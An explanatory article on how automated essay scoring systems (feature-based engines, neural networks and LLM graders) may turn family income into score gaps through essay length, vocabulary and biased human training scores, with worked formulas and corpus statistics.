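# Family Income, Test Coaching and Automated Essay Scores

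## What is an automated writing score, and how could family income distort it?

Automated essay scoring means using a computer program to score a written response. In most cases, the program predicts the score a human reader would have given. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program that predicted readers' scores from word count, sentence length and punctuation. Large testing programs now depend on such software. In spring 2024, Texas put 9.7 million written answers from its reading and language arts tests through a scoring program, and about 72 percent of them were scored by the program alone, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

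American students from higher-income families get higher writing scores on average. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, measured a gap of 0.67 points on a six-point scale in PERSUADE, an open collection of nearly 26,000 persuasive essays from grades 6 to 12. Human readers gave those scores, and software trained to imitate them will tend to reproduce such a gap, though it may widen or narrow it. It is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects better writing, partly because few studies record income, test preparation and machine scores for the same students. Most of the direct evidence is American.

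### Three kinds of system

The oldest systems work from essay features, which are measurable properties of a text such as its word count, average word length or number of errors. Developers choose the features by hand, then use a statistical method, in the simplest case linear regression, to find the weights that best predict the scores people gave to a set of essays. To score a new essay, the program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Later systems such as e-rater, from the testing organization ETS, kept this design and added more features. The program in Texas uses measures of grammar, spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with measures of the answer's meaning. It runs two models on each essay, one trained on the first reader's scores and one on the second's, and combines their predictions.

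A human reader is supposed to compare the essay with a rubric, the written description of what each score level requires. A feature-based program does not make that comparison. As the Center for Assessment, an American testing consultancy, points out in *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, the human scores determine which features count and by how much.

Neural networks don't need a hand-made list of features. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, started with XLNet, a language model that had already learned the patterns of English from a large body of text. They trained it further on 12,422 PERSUADE essays, adjusting its internal values to shrink the squared distance between its output and the human score, and tested it on 10,356 others. Such a model can learn to use essay length without being programmed to count words, if length helps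 predict the scores readers give. Ormerod had earlier shown that essay length could be recovered from inside a similar model. Feature-based programs and neural networks like this one are both scoring engines, meaning models trained on human-scored essays to predict a human score.

An LLM grader needs no such training. It is a general-purpose large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, instructed to score an essay against a rubric. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 22 of these models the same prompt. It included the official rubric and one essay, but no scored examples. It instructed the model to act as an expert rater and give a whole-number score from 1 to 6 with a reason.

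### How testers report agreement

Developers judge all of these systems mainly by how well they match human readers, and three statistics do most of the work.

Exact agreement is the share of essays on which machine and reader give the same score. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on the scale, as does the looser measure that counts a one-point miss as a match. In the sample that Rangel and Davalos used, 85 percent of essays had human scores of 2, 3 or 4. The 18 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) came within a point of the human score on 82 to 95 percent of essays but matched it exactly on only 36 to 49 percent.

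Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for agreement by luck and punishes large misses more than small ones:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,N_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,C_{ab}}$$

Here $N_{ab}$ is the number of essays to which the reader gave score $a$ and the machine gave score $b$, and $C_{ab}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Because the misses are squared, a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Unlike QWK, an ordinary correlation ignores a constant difference between the two sets of scores, so a machine that scored every essay one point too low would have a correlation of 1 with the readers but a QWK well below 1.

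The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the engine's average score minus the readers' average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On the conventions part of the grade 3 essay in Texas, readers averaged 1.54 out of 4 and the engine averaged 1.39, about a tenth of a standard deviation lower.

Testing programs commonly ask for a QWK of at least 0.70 and an SMD no larger than 0.15. The reason for the QWK threshold, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), is that a model at 0.70 accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores. Trained engines easily exceed 0.70. Texas reported QWKs between 0.81 and 0.92 for its essays, and XLNet reached 0.86 on PERSUADE, where the QWK between two human readers is 0.745. XLNet had a slight advantage in that comparison because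 it was predicting the final score, which is steadier than one reader's opinion. LLM graders vary far more. Li and colleagues found QWKs from 0.00 to 0.97 across 65 studies. Without adjustment to the human scale, the open-weight models in Rangel and Davalos's test ranged from 0.27 to 0.60, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 on a smaller set of 50 essays.

These statistics have a serious weakness for studying income because they treat the human score as correct. If readers mark down low-income students for no good reason, an engine that copies the readers perfectly still gets a QWK of 1. The SMD can also miss errors because it averages over all students. It would be zero if an engine scored half the students too high and the other half too low by the same amount.

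### Skill, confounds and the routes from income to score

We can call a score distorted only if we know what it should have measured, which test designers call the construct. *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) defines the construct as the set of related knowledge, skills and abilities that a test is designed to measure, and calls a test fair when differences in scores come only from differences in those skills. Score differences with any other cause are construct-irrelevant variance. One of the paper's examples is the screen resolution of the test-room computer, which affected scores on at least some tests.

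Much construct-irrelevant variance, meaning score differences that don't reflect the skill being tested, is unrelated to family background and only adds noise. A confound here is an influence of family background on the score that does not pass through that skill. Casabianca and colleagues note that machine scores match readers' underlying judgment imperfectly, which leaves room for irrelevant variance, and that this variance could be correlated with group membership.

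Higher family income can raise scores by helping some students write better, because it pays for books, tutoring and schools that have time to teach writing. A score gap that arises this way is not a measurement error, however unequal the students' upbringings. Madnani and colleagues expect some differences between groups for this reason, though they want testers to investigate any large enough to matter.

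Family income can also distort a score through features that earn more credit than the skill behind them deserves. Good writers tend to write longer essays, so word count helps predict human readers' scores, and trained engines give it weight, though the amount varies by engine. That weight applies to every long essay, including those that are long for other reasons.

Finally, the human scores used to train an engine may already be biased. Kunievsky and Pertusi mention severe readers, implicit prejudice and the chance that low-income students' essays go to stricter readers. They add that readers may mistake a badly expressed idea for a weak one. The engine has no other standard to learn from, so it will reproduce any such bias. An LLM grader learns from an enormous amount of human writing rather than from one test's readers, and Kwako and Ormerod warn that such models can inherit the biases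 in that writing. A tester who then adjusts the LLM's scores to fit human ones also introduces any bias the readers had.

### Two invented students

Suppose Anna and Beth argue equally well, and each spends 25 minutes typing an essay for the same test. Anna has had a laptop at home for years and types 24 words a minute, so she writes 600 words. Beth types 14 words a minute and writes 350. Both make the same case from the same evidence, and Anna's extra words only restate it.

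A formula from Rangel and Davalos shows what could happen next. They combined the average score from three LLM graders, $\bar m$, with the length of the essay, and fitted the combination to 100 human-scored essays. In one of their runs the result was

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,\bar m + 1.39\,\ln(\text{words})$$

An essay gets a 3 if $s$ is above 2.52 and a 4 if it is above 3.43. If all three LLM graders give both essays a 3, Beth's $s$ is 2.94 and her final score is 3, while Anna's $s$ is 3.69 and her final score is 4. The 0.75 difference in $s$ comes entirely from 1.39 × ln(600/350).

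The formula rewards length because it was fitted to human scores, which rose steeply with length in the study (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the longer essay always scored higher). Whether Anna's extra point is unfair depends on the construct, which is the skill the test is meant to measure. Madnani and colleagues accept that fluency is part of writing proficiency, so they do not object to some link between length and score, but they think longer essays should not automatically score higher. If the test is for argument, Anna gained the point through her typing speed, which becomes a confound if it rises with family income. If the state wants students who can write quickly on a computer, the point reflects her greater skill at what is being tested.

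Someone who saw only the two scores could not tell which story was true. Anna might have spent her 250 extra words on a second, well-supported reason. Or the essays might have been equally long, and the formula might have picked up readers' fondness for a turn of phrase that Anna learned at home. The scores would be 4 and 3 every time. The same trouble arises with group averages, where the gap is a sum:

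score gap = part from skill + part from over-rewarded features + part from biased readers

Only the total gap is visible, so a gap of 0.67 points could come entirely from skill, or 0.27 from skill and 0.20 from each of the other two sources, and the averages would be the same. Kwako and Ormerod say that the source of such differences cannot be determined without further information, such as a set of test questions already known to be free of bias. PERSUADE has no such information, and they knew of no public dataset that would allow the analysis. Comparing students who received the same human score isolates what the machine adds, but a difference could mean either that the machine has introduced a bias or that it has removed a bias the readers had.

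### How studies measure family background

Socioeconomic status (SES) covers a family's income, education and occupation. Essay studies seldom have data on all three. They most often use eligibility for federal aid instead, which in American schools usually means free or reduced-price meals. PERSUADE records federal aid eligibility for 20,759 of its essays, about 80 percent.

Children qualify for free school meals if their household income is at most 130 percent of the federal poverty level, and for reduced-price meals if it is at most 185 percent, according to Landers's *Amending Eligibility Rules for Free and Reduced-Price School Meals*. For a family of four in 2025, the limits were $41,795 and about $59,478, according to the PRiME Center's *A PRiMER On Free and Reduced-Price Lunch*. A yes-or-no marker of eligibility puts families just above the upper limit in the same group as millionaires.

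Free-lunch status also misclassifies many families. In *A Poor Poverty Measure* (Education Next, 2023), Ishtiaque Fazlul, Cory Koedel and Eric Parsons compared Missouri's free-lunch rolls with direct certification, which enrolls children automatically when their families already receive benefits such as food assistance. The lunch rolls flagged 39 percent more children as living below 130 percent of the poverty line. Schools rarely check parents' income forms. Schools with enough directly certified students may count every student as eligible, and one school in three did so in 2021–22, according to the education news site K-12 Dive.

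Errors like these tend to make a gap look smaller than it is. If 139 students are labeled low-income and only 100 of them are, 28 percent of the group is mislabeled. If the other 39 write like their better-off classmates, a true gap of one point would appear as 0.72. Their family incomes are probably just above the cutoff, so the gap is likely understated by less than that.

The lunch rolls also miss some children who appear eligible. Domina, Brummet and colleagues (2017) compared lunch records with household income in *Capturing more than poverty*. In the California district they studied, 13 percent of the students who had not signed up appeared eligible from their families' tax records, according to K-12 Dive. Lunch status captured rather little of the variation in income, but it picked up some educational disadvantage that the tax data missed.

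Studies of college applicants use other markers of family income. An application fee waiver identifies applicants who have shown or declared financial need, but it misses those who qualify and never ask, and it doesn't distinguish among those who pay. Self-reported income allows finer comparisons, but a seventeen-year-old may not know the figure. Parental education is easier to report and doesn't change when a parent loses a job, but it is only a rough guide to income because parents with the same education can earn very different amounts.

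Combining several markers works better than choosing one. In 2024, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the federal government's sample test of American students, introduced an index of socioeconomic status. The index combines a student's economic disadvantage, the share of disadvantaged students at the school and the number of books at home. A second version, for grades 8 and 12, adds parental education. NCES, the federal education statistics office, reports that the four components together explained more of the variation in performance than any one of them did. Essay collections rarely include that much detail, and a gap between applicants with and without fee waivers is not equivalent to a gap between students who do and do not qualify for school meals.

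## How do length and vocabulary turn into a score?

Ellis Page, who started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in 1964, knew that his computer could not judge the things teachers value in an essay. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he coined the word "trin" for an intrinsic quality that matters to a reader, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for something the computer can measure that tends to accompany a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

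Clerks typed 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 onto punched cards, and at least four teachers judged each essay. The program measured 30 proxes. Average word length had a correlation of 0.51 with the teachers' judgments, the number of words 0.32, and the use of common words −0.48. Page then used multiple regression to weight the proxes. Common words had a weight of only −0.07, presumably because word length already provided most of the same information. The number of words had the largest weight, 0.32.

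Together the 30 proxes had a correlation of 0.71 with the human judgments. Page also tried the weights on 138 essays by other students and printed the correlations between the computer and four human judges under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" They ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer did not stand out from the judges, even though his programs largely ignored word order.

A prox can predict scores well without being the reason readers gave those scores. Page still relied on proxes three decades later, when he tested newer software on 1,314 essays from a teacher licensing exam. Education Week (1995) used length as its example of a prox, because readers tended to give longer essays higher scores.

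### What e-rater counts

ETS has used its e-rater engine since 1999 and has published more about it than rival companies have about theirs. Early versions drew on about 50 features, and an automatic procedure picked the eight to twelve that best predicted human readers' scores on each essay question. *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (Attali and Burstein, 2004) reported that some of these features indirectly measured essay length. The new version used twelve fixed features, including word count, so that developers could control how much length affected the score. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) described a later version with ten features and no separate word count.

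| Feature | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Errors or stylistic faults of each kind, relative to the number of words |
| Organization | How many parts of a five-paragraph essay the program finds |
| Development | Average number of words in each part |
| Vocabulary | How common the essay's words are in general English |
| Word length | Average number of letters per word |
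| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Which score level's sample essays use the most similar words, and how similar the words are to those in the best essays |

The organization feature gives credit for an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion, but no extra credit for a fourth main point. Students can learn this plan as a template.

The score still depended on length after the word count was dropped. Organization reflects the number of parts in an essay, and development reflects their average length. Multiplying those two numbers gives the number of words in those parts, so the two features together carry much the same information as a word count. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, a critique of automated scoring from MIT, Perelman reports that two ETS researchers found they could substitute word count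 for both features.

Length also affects the error rates. Many essays have no errors of a given kind, which makes the raw rates awkward to handle statistically, so the program adds one to every error count before dividing by the number of words. An error-free essay therefore gets a rate of 1 in 350 if it has 350 words, but a lower rate of 1 in 600 if it has 600.

Some of the vocabulary measures in the 2004 version had a similar problem. One was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Although a higher ratio suggests a richer vocabulary, it correlated negatively with human scores in every grade and test, from −0.28 to −0.49, most likely because longer essays repeat more words. Another measure was based on roughly the fifth-rarest word in the essay, and someone who writes more has more chances to use five rare words. The 2006 version dropped the ratio and based the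 rarity measure on words across the essay.

Rare words had a fairly strong link with scores in the 2004 data, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.58 in size. Average word length had a weaker link, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.38. Perelman objects that these measures favor "egregious" over "bad" and "plethora" over "many", which most guides to plain English advise against. He accepts that scientists and engineers have good reasons for some of their jargon.

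The topic features compare an essay's words with those in essays that people have already scored. Each word gets a weight:

$$W_i = \frac{F_i}{F_{\max}}\,\log\frac{N}{N_i}$$

$F_i$ is the number of times the word appears in the essay, $F_{\max}$ is the count for the essay's most frequent word, $N$ is the number of training essays, and $N_i$ is the number that contain the word. A word found in every training essay gets a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The program lists the weights for the essay's words, makes a similar list for each score level, and measures how closely the essay's list resembles each of the others. The comparison ignores word order, so an essay can match the best ones without making sense. In the 2006 models, these two features had only about 15 percent of the total weight.

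### From features to a score

Features come in different units, so e-rater first puts them on a common scale. It then takes a weighted average and adjusts the result to the human scale:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad Z=\sum_i w_i z_i,\qquad \text{score}=M+\frac{S}{S_Z}\,Z$$

Here $x_i$ is the essay's value on feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the feature's average and standard deviation. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. $M$ and $S$ are the average and standard deviation of the human scores, and $S_Z$ is the standard deviation of $Z$. The program reverses the sign of $z_i$ for features where less is better, such as error rates, and rounds the final result to a whole score.

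The weights usually come from regression, which finds the values of $\beta$ that make this sum as small as possible, where $h_e$ is the human score of essay $e$:

$$\sum_e \Big(h_e-\beta_0-\sum_i \beta_i z_{ie}\Big)^2$$

Each feature's relative weight is its $\beta_i$ divided by the sum of all the $\beta_i$. A feature gets a large weight if it helps predict the human score beyond what the other features predict. In the 2004 models without word count, the number of essay parts had the largest weight, 26 to 35 percent in grades 6 to 9, and the average length of the parts came next. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, point out that such weights best predict the scores given by a particular group of readers and can change from one essay question to the next.

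To see how the equation works, suppose a simplified engine with four features scores the essays of Anna and Beth, the invented students who argue equally well, Anna in 600 words and Beth in 350. The averages and standard deviations below come from Attali and Burstein's 2004 data, but **the weights and the essays are invented**.

| Feature | Average (standard deviation) | Invented weight | Anna's value | Beth's value | Added to Anna's $Z$ | Added to Beth's $Z$ |
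|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization (0 means all eight parts are present) | −3.0 (2.4) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Development (words per part) | 47.3 (26.3) | 0.30 | 75 | 43.75 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Word length (letters) | 4.5 (0.5) | 0.15 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mechanics (errors per 100 words) | 2.74 (3.81) | 0.20 | 4 | 4 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | | **0.69** | **0.33** |

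If human scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and $Z$ has a standard deviation of 0.6, the score is 3.5 + 2$Z$. Anna gets 4.9, which rounds to 5, and Beth gets 4.2, which rounds to 4. The whole difference comes from Anna's extra 250 words. Word count is not itself a feature, but the extra words make each part of her essay longer. Beth could add 0.3 points by raising her average word length from 4.5 letters to 5.

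Regression predictions vary less than the human scores they are meant to match. ETS therefore stretched e-rater's scores to have the same spread as a human reader's, even though a narrower spread generally gives higher agreement. This widens any gap between two groups' average predictions by the same factor.

Developers have some choice over the weights. Attali and Burstein found in 2006 that scores from a single fixed set of weights agreed with readers about as well as those from weights fitted separately to each question. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, gave every feature equal weight. The resulting scores were just as reliable but correlated significantly less with length.

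### How much of the score follows length

Attali and Burstein's 2004 analysis covered almost 18,000 essays from school writing software and two ETS-run tests, the GMAT for business school applicants and the TOEFL for learners of English. The correlation between word count and the average human score ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. Squaring these correlations shows that length can statistically account for 50 to 69 percent of the variation in scores. Attali and Burstein later wrote that a program that scored essays only by length could agree with human readers almost as well as readers agree with each other, but would clearly not be valid.

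Chodorow and Burstein (2004) found in *Beyond Essay Length* that the 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the variation in the scores human readers gave TOEFL essays beyond what length explained. A 2001 version did significantly better by relying more on topic and vocabulary. Average scores from both human readers and the 2001 version differed among native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for length.

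An engine can also give length more weight than human readers do. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, cite evidence that standard e-rater models did so on essays from NAEP, a federal test given to a sample of students.

The public argument over length intensified in 2005, when the SAT college admission test added a 25-minute handwritten essay scored by human readers. Perelman looked at a small number of scored essays used to train those readers and told a reporter that anyone who graded them by length alone would "be right over 90 percent of the time."

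The College Board, which owns the SAT, responded with its own study. In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw examined 2,820 essays from the first three sittings and found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score. Length accounted for 39 percent of the variation in scores. One essay of 220 words, well below the average of 290, scored 11 out of 12. The College Board's result is not directly comparable with Perelman's, which was the share of essays graded correctly, but the College Board's sample was far larger and more representative of test-takers. The correlation was slightly lower for Black and Hispanic students (0.59) than for White students (0.61) or Asian students (0.65), but the differences were not statistically significant.

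Perelman later argued that short time limits cause much of the link between length and score. He compared data from several tests and found that length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20 percent when they had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. In one study of untimed psychology essays, length accounted for 1.7 percent.

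Speed plausibly matters less when everyone has time to finish, but these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of time because the tasks and students differed too. The psychology essays also had a limit of 1,250 words, and if most students write close to the limit, length varies too little to predict much.

### Length in neural networks and LLM graders

A neural network turns an essay into a long list of numbers, $h$, and calculates the score as a weighted sum of them. To see whether the list contains information about length, researchers keep the network fixed and fit a second set of weights that predicts word count:

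$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+b,\qquad \text{word count}\approx v\cdot h+c$$

Kwako and Ormerod call length an implicit feature of the network if the second equation works well. Ormerod's 2022 finding about length came from a model trained on ASAP, a public collection of student essays.

The test shows that the network encodes the information, but the score may not depend on it. Kwako and Ormerod make the same point about students' demographic traits, which they partly recovered from their own engine with the same kind of test. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) instead takes scores from a neural network called DeBERTa and tries to reproduce them from 61 observable text features. A close match would show that the features track the scores, but not that they cause them. To show causation, researchers would have to add words to an essay without improving it and see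 whether its score rises.

LLM graders may give length less credit than people do. In Rangel and Davalos's formula, longer essays got higher predicted human scores even when the LLM scores were the same. But this could also happen if LLM scores are a noisy measure of quality and length supplies some of the missing information.

The evidence on style is more direct. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 essay questions, then rewrote each in informal language, with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, or with grammatical errors, while trying to keep the content the same. Two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the answers from 1 to 10 with instructions to ignore grammar, style and informal English.

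| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama | Points lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes made little difference to mathematics and programming answers. The instruction to ignore style clearly failed for these essays. Some of the lost points might reflect lost precision, though, because a slangy rewrite can blur an argument as well as change its tone. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

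High agreement with human readers does not show whether an LLM grader relies on length. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) describe the AI judges that their company, No More Marking, uses to choose the better of two pieces of writing. The AI judges agree with people 82 to 83 percent of the time, while two people agree about 85 percent of the time. They take this as a sign that the AI judges writing on broadly the same qualities as people do. They also warn that an AI could be highly consistent while measuring only length, and that teachers would then eventually teach children to be long-winded.

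### Are longer essays better?

Length probably does partly reflect skill. Kobrin and colleagues point out that a writer needs some space to develop a point of view, and the SAT's scoring guide told readers to consider how well students did so. A student who can produce a second reason and a worked-out example in 25 minutes has shown more skill than one who makes a single bare assertion. When essays differ in this way, length is a fair sign of quality, and an engine that uses it is often right.

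Readers may also reward length itself. On the handwritten SAT essay, students who reached the second page averaged 7.2 points out of 12, compared with 6.5 for those who did not, even after the College Board adjusted for word count. Students with larger handwriting could therefore have scored higher, but the study did not assign handwriting size, so something else about the essays might explain the difference.

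Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with 2,389 English essays by students in Germany and Switzerland. Students with better English wrote somewhat longer essays (a correlation of 0.36). English proficiency, cognitive ability and a few background variables together explained 38 percent of the variation in human scores, and adding length raised this to 62 percent. The extra 24 percentage points could reflect a bias toward long essays, but they could also reflect writing skill, because the proficiency measure included no separate writing test, only reading and listening tests, school grades and students' confidence in their writing.

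To test whether length had an effect of its own, the researchers then asked 84 trainee teachers to rate short and long essays that had received the same scores from expert readers. The trainees rated the short essays higher, with an average of 3.11 compared with 2.70 for the long ones, on a scale from 0 to 5. The difference was largest among weak essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

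The trainees may have been too hard on long essays, perhaps because longer texts contain more mistakes. Or the experts may have been too generous to long essays, in which case a long essay with an expert score of 2 really was worse than a short one with the same score. Fleckenstein and colleagues think the experts' preference for length was at least partly justified, because it seemed implausible that untrained raters would be less biased than trained ones. Their argument is reasonable but assumes that training removes this bias. Two earlier studies they cite found a slightly stronger link between length and score among experienced readers than among novices.

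Longer essays probably earn some credit for real skill and some that they don't deserve, but these studies cannot show how much of each. If students from higher-income families write longer essays, a feature-based engine will give them both kinds of credit.

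## How closely do length and vocabulary follow family income, and why?

American students from low-income families write noticeably shorter essays than other students. They also use fewer abstract nouns and slightly shorter words, but their vocabulary is nearly as varied. The main evidence comes from PERSUADE, the open collection of school essays with the 0.67-point score gap.

### The PERSUADE essays

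PERSUADE stands for Persuasive Essays for Rating, Selecting, and Understanding Argumentative and Discourse Elements. According to The Learning Agency's *Improving Student Writing Through AI*, the creators selected the essays from about 600,000 that eight organizations and states supplied. They wanted to help developers build software that could assess the claims and evidence in student writing. Scott Crossley and colleagues introduced the current version in *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* (2024), adding an overall quality score for each essay.

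Students in grades 6 to 12 answered 15 prompts. Eight prompts asked for an opinion, for example on whether students or teachers should design summer projects. The other seven came with a text to read first, such as an article about driverless cars. Trained readers used a version of the SAT essay rubric to score each essay from 1 to 6 without seeing each other's scores, and a third reader settled disagreements. About 45 percent of the writers were White, 25 percent Hispanic and 19 percent Black.

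The only measure of family income is eligibility for federal aid, which is recorded for 12 of the 15 prompts. Eligible (low-income) students wrote 9,643 of the essays with this information, and ineligible students wrote 11,116. The ineligible group is called higher-income here, although it includes students from families just above the cutoff.

The two groups differ in race as well as income. About 63 percent of the higher-income students are White, compared with 25 percent of the low-income students. Because the creators chose the essays to develop software, the differences between groups may not match those in the whole country.

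### Which features differ most

Kunievsky and Pertusi used language-analysis programs to measure 355 features of style in each essay and published group averages for some of them. A gap of 83 words is hard to compare with a gap of a tenth of a letter per word. The standardized difference, $d$, makes them comparable by dividing each gap by the feature's standard deviation.

The paper reports standard errors instead of standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so multiplying by that square root recovers the standard deviation. For word count, with $L$ for low-income and $H$ for higher-income students:

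$$s_L=1.756\sqrt{9643}\approx172,\qquad s_H=1.932\sqrt{11116}\approx204$$

Pooling the two, with more weight on the larger group, gives the standard deviation to divide by:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{9642\,s_L^2+11115\,s_H^2}{20757}}\approx190,\qquad d=\frac{451.0-368.4}{190}\approx0.44$$

The same steps give the other values.

| Feature | Low-income average | Higher-income average | Pooled standard deviation | $d$ |
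|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score (1 to 6) | 2.98 | 3.65 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| Number of words | 368 | 451 | 190 | 0.44 |
| Nominalizations | 8.9 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 0.39 |
| Letters per word | 4.30 | 4.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | 54.2 | 56.2 | 12.8 | 0.16 |
| Words per clause | 11.9 | 12.3 | 3.0 | 0.14 |

Essay length separates the groups almost three times as well as vocabulary variety does. The variety measure, MTLD, is roughly the number of words a student writes before repetition pushes the share of different words below a fixed threshold. Unlike the simple ratio in early versions of e-rater, it doesn't automatically fall as an essay gets longer.

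The difference in word length is less than a tenth of a letter, but students vary so little on this measure that it amounts to about 0.3 standard deviations. The published standard errors have only one significant digit, so the true $d$ could be from about 0.27 to 0.37.

Nominalizations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "participation" from "participate". Higher-income students used about 50 percent more of them, partly because their essays were longer. Dividing the group averages gives 3.0 nominalizations per 100 words for higher-income students and 2.4 for low-income students. At that lower rate, an essay of 451 words, the higher-income average, would contain 10.9. Length therefore accounts for about 2.0 of the 4.5 extra nominalizations, and a more noun-heavy style accounts for the other 2.5.

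Both groups wrote similar sentences. Kwako and Ormerod report an average of 22 sentences per essay for students without an economic disadvantage and 18 for students with one, or about 20 words per sentence in both groups. The low-income essays scored slightly higher on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, a readability formula based on the length of sentences and words (grade 9.2, compared with 8.9). This probably doesn't mean their writing was more sophisticated, since English learners had the highest grade level of any group (10.7) but the lowest average score, and run-on sentences can raise the grade level just as complex ones do. Words that signal a cause or purpose were, if anything, slightly rarer in higher-income students' essays.

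The effect of each difference on an essay's score is proportional to the weight the scoring engine gives that feature. In the invented four-feature engine that scored Anna and Beth, an extra 83 words spread over eight parts of an essay would add about 0.24 points, and the difference in word length would add about 0.06. Essay length has the larger effect in this engine because the groups differ more on it and the engine gives it more weight.

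All the standardized differences above are probably somewhat too large, because the two groups had different mixes of grades. The oldest students wrote 19 percent of the higher-income essays but only 10 percent of the low-income ones. In every grade Kunievsky and Pertusi report, the score gap was smaller than the overall gap of 0.67 points. It was 0.24 points in grade 6 and between 0.48 and 0.58 in grades 8 to 11. Weighting these gaps by the number of essays in each grade suggests that between a sixth and a third of the overall gap comes from the mix of grades and prompts. That mix probably also accounts for some of the gap in length.

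Race does not account for the whole score gap either. It was 0.57 points among White students and 0.75 among all others.

### Guessing income from an essay

Single features separate the groups only weakly, but a language model can use many features of the text at once. Kunievsky and Pertusi used BERT, an older language model from Google, to turn each essay into a long list of numbers called an embedding. They then predicted each student's economic status from the embedding, with an AUC of 0.705.

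AUC stands for "area under the curve". Here it measures how often the model, given essays from one randomly chosen low-income student and one randomly chosen higher-income student, correctly identifies which student is low-income. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The model's AUC was about 0.7, so it was right for about seven in ten pairs.

For comparison, if word counts followed a bell curve, picking the author of the shorter essay would be right about 62 percent of the time. Picking the author of the lower-scoring essay would be right about 66 percent of the time. The embedding therefore contains some information about economic status that neither length nor the score provides.

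Part of that information might be the topic. The groups did not answer the prompts in equal proportions, so a model that could tell which prompt an essay answered would have a clue to the student's status. Kwako and Ormerod avoided this problem by reporting results for each prompt separately. They trained versions of XLNet, the language model they had also used for scoring, to predict economic status from the essays, and measured success with Cohen's kappa:

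$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of students the model classified correctly, and $p_e$ is the share it would have classified correctly by chance. With only two categories, kappa is the same as QWK, so 0 again means no better than chance and 1 means no mistakes.

Without the one prompt that had only seven test essays, the kappas ranged from 0.04 to 0.46, with a median of 0.31. If half the students were low-income and the model labeled half of them that way, a kappa of 0.31 would mean it was right about 66 percent of the time. The AUC of 0.705 corresponds to about 65 percent under similar assumptions. The two studies' results are close, even though they used different models and tests. Topic can't explain the result within a single prompt.

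Kappa was highest on a prompt about distance learning and lowest on the one about driverless cars. The model also identified English learners unusually well on the distance-learning prompt, with a kappa of 0.77, so some of what looks like a sign of income there may reflect language background.

Kwako and Ormerod also tried to predict status from the internal features of their scoring engine. The kappas were lower, from 0.07 to 0.28, with a median of 0.19.

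The scores alone would predict status about as well. With a score gap of 0.60 standard deviations and two groups of equal size, labeling every below-average scorer as low-income would be right about 62 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.24. The engine's features may therefore predict income only because they reflect quality as readers judged it. Kwako and Ormerod point out that they didn't adjust for differences in scores.

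### Home computers and typing

PERSUADE has no information about students' computers, typing speed or teaching, so it can't show why low-income students write less. NAEP, a federal test given to a sample of students, has some of this information. In 2011 it gave eighth graders two 30-minute writing tasks on computers, recorded how many keys they pressed, and surveyed students and teachers about how they used technology. *Prior technology exposure, keyboard/mouse activity, and writing achievement* (Tate, 2018) analyzes the results for about 24,000 students. Tate did part of this work with Mark Warschauer and Jamal Abedi.

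More than 90 percent of the students had a computer at home, so owning one did little to predict scores. But students who often used a computer for school writing scored higher than students of the same gender, race, lunch eligibility and parental education who did so less often. Writing emails or blogs had no such link with scores.

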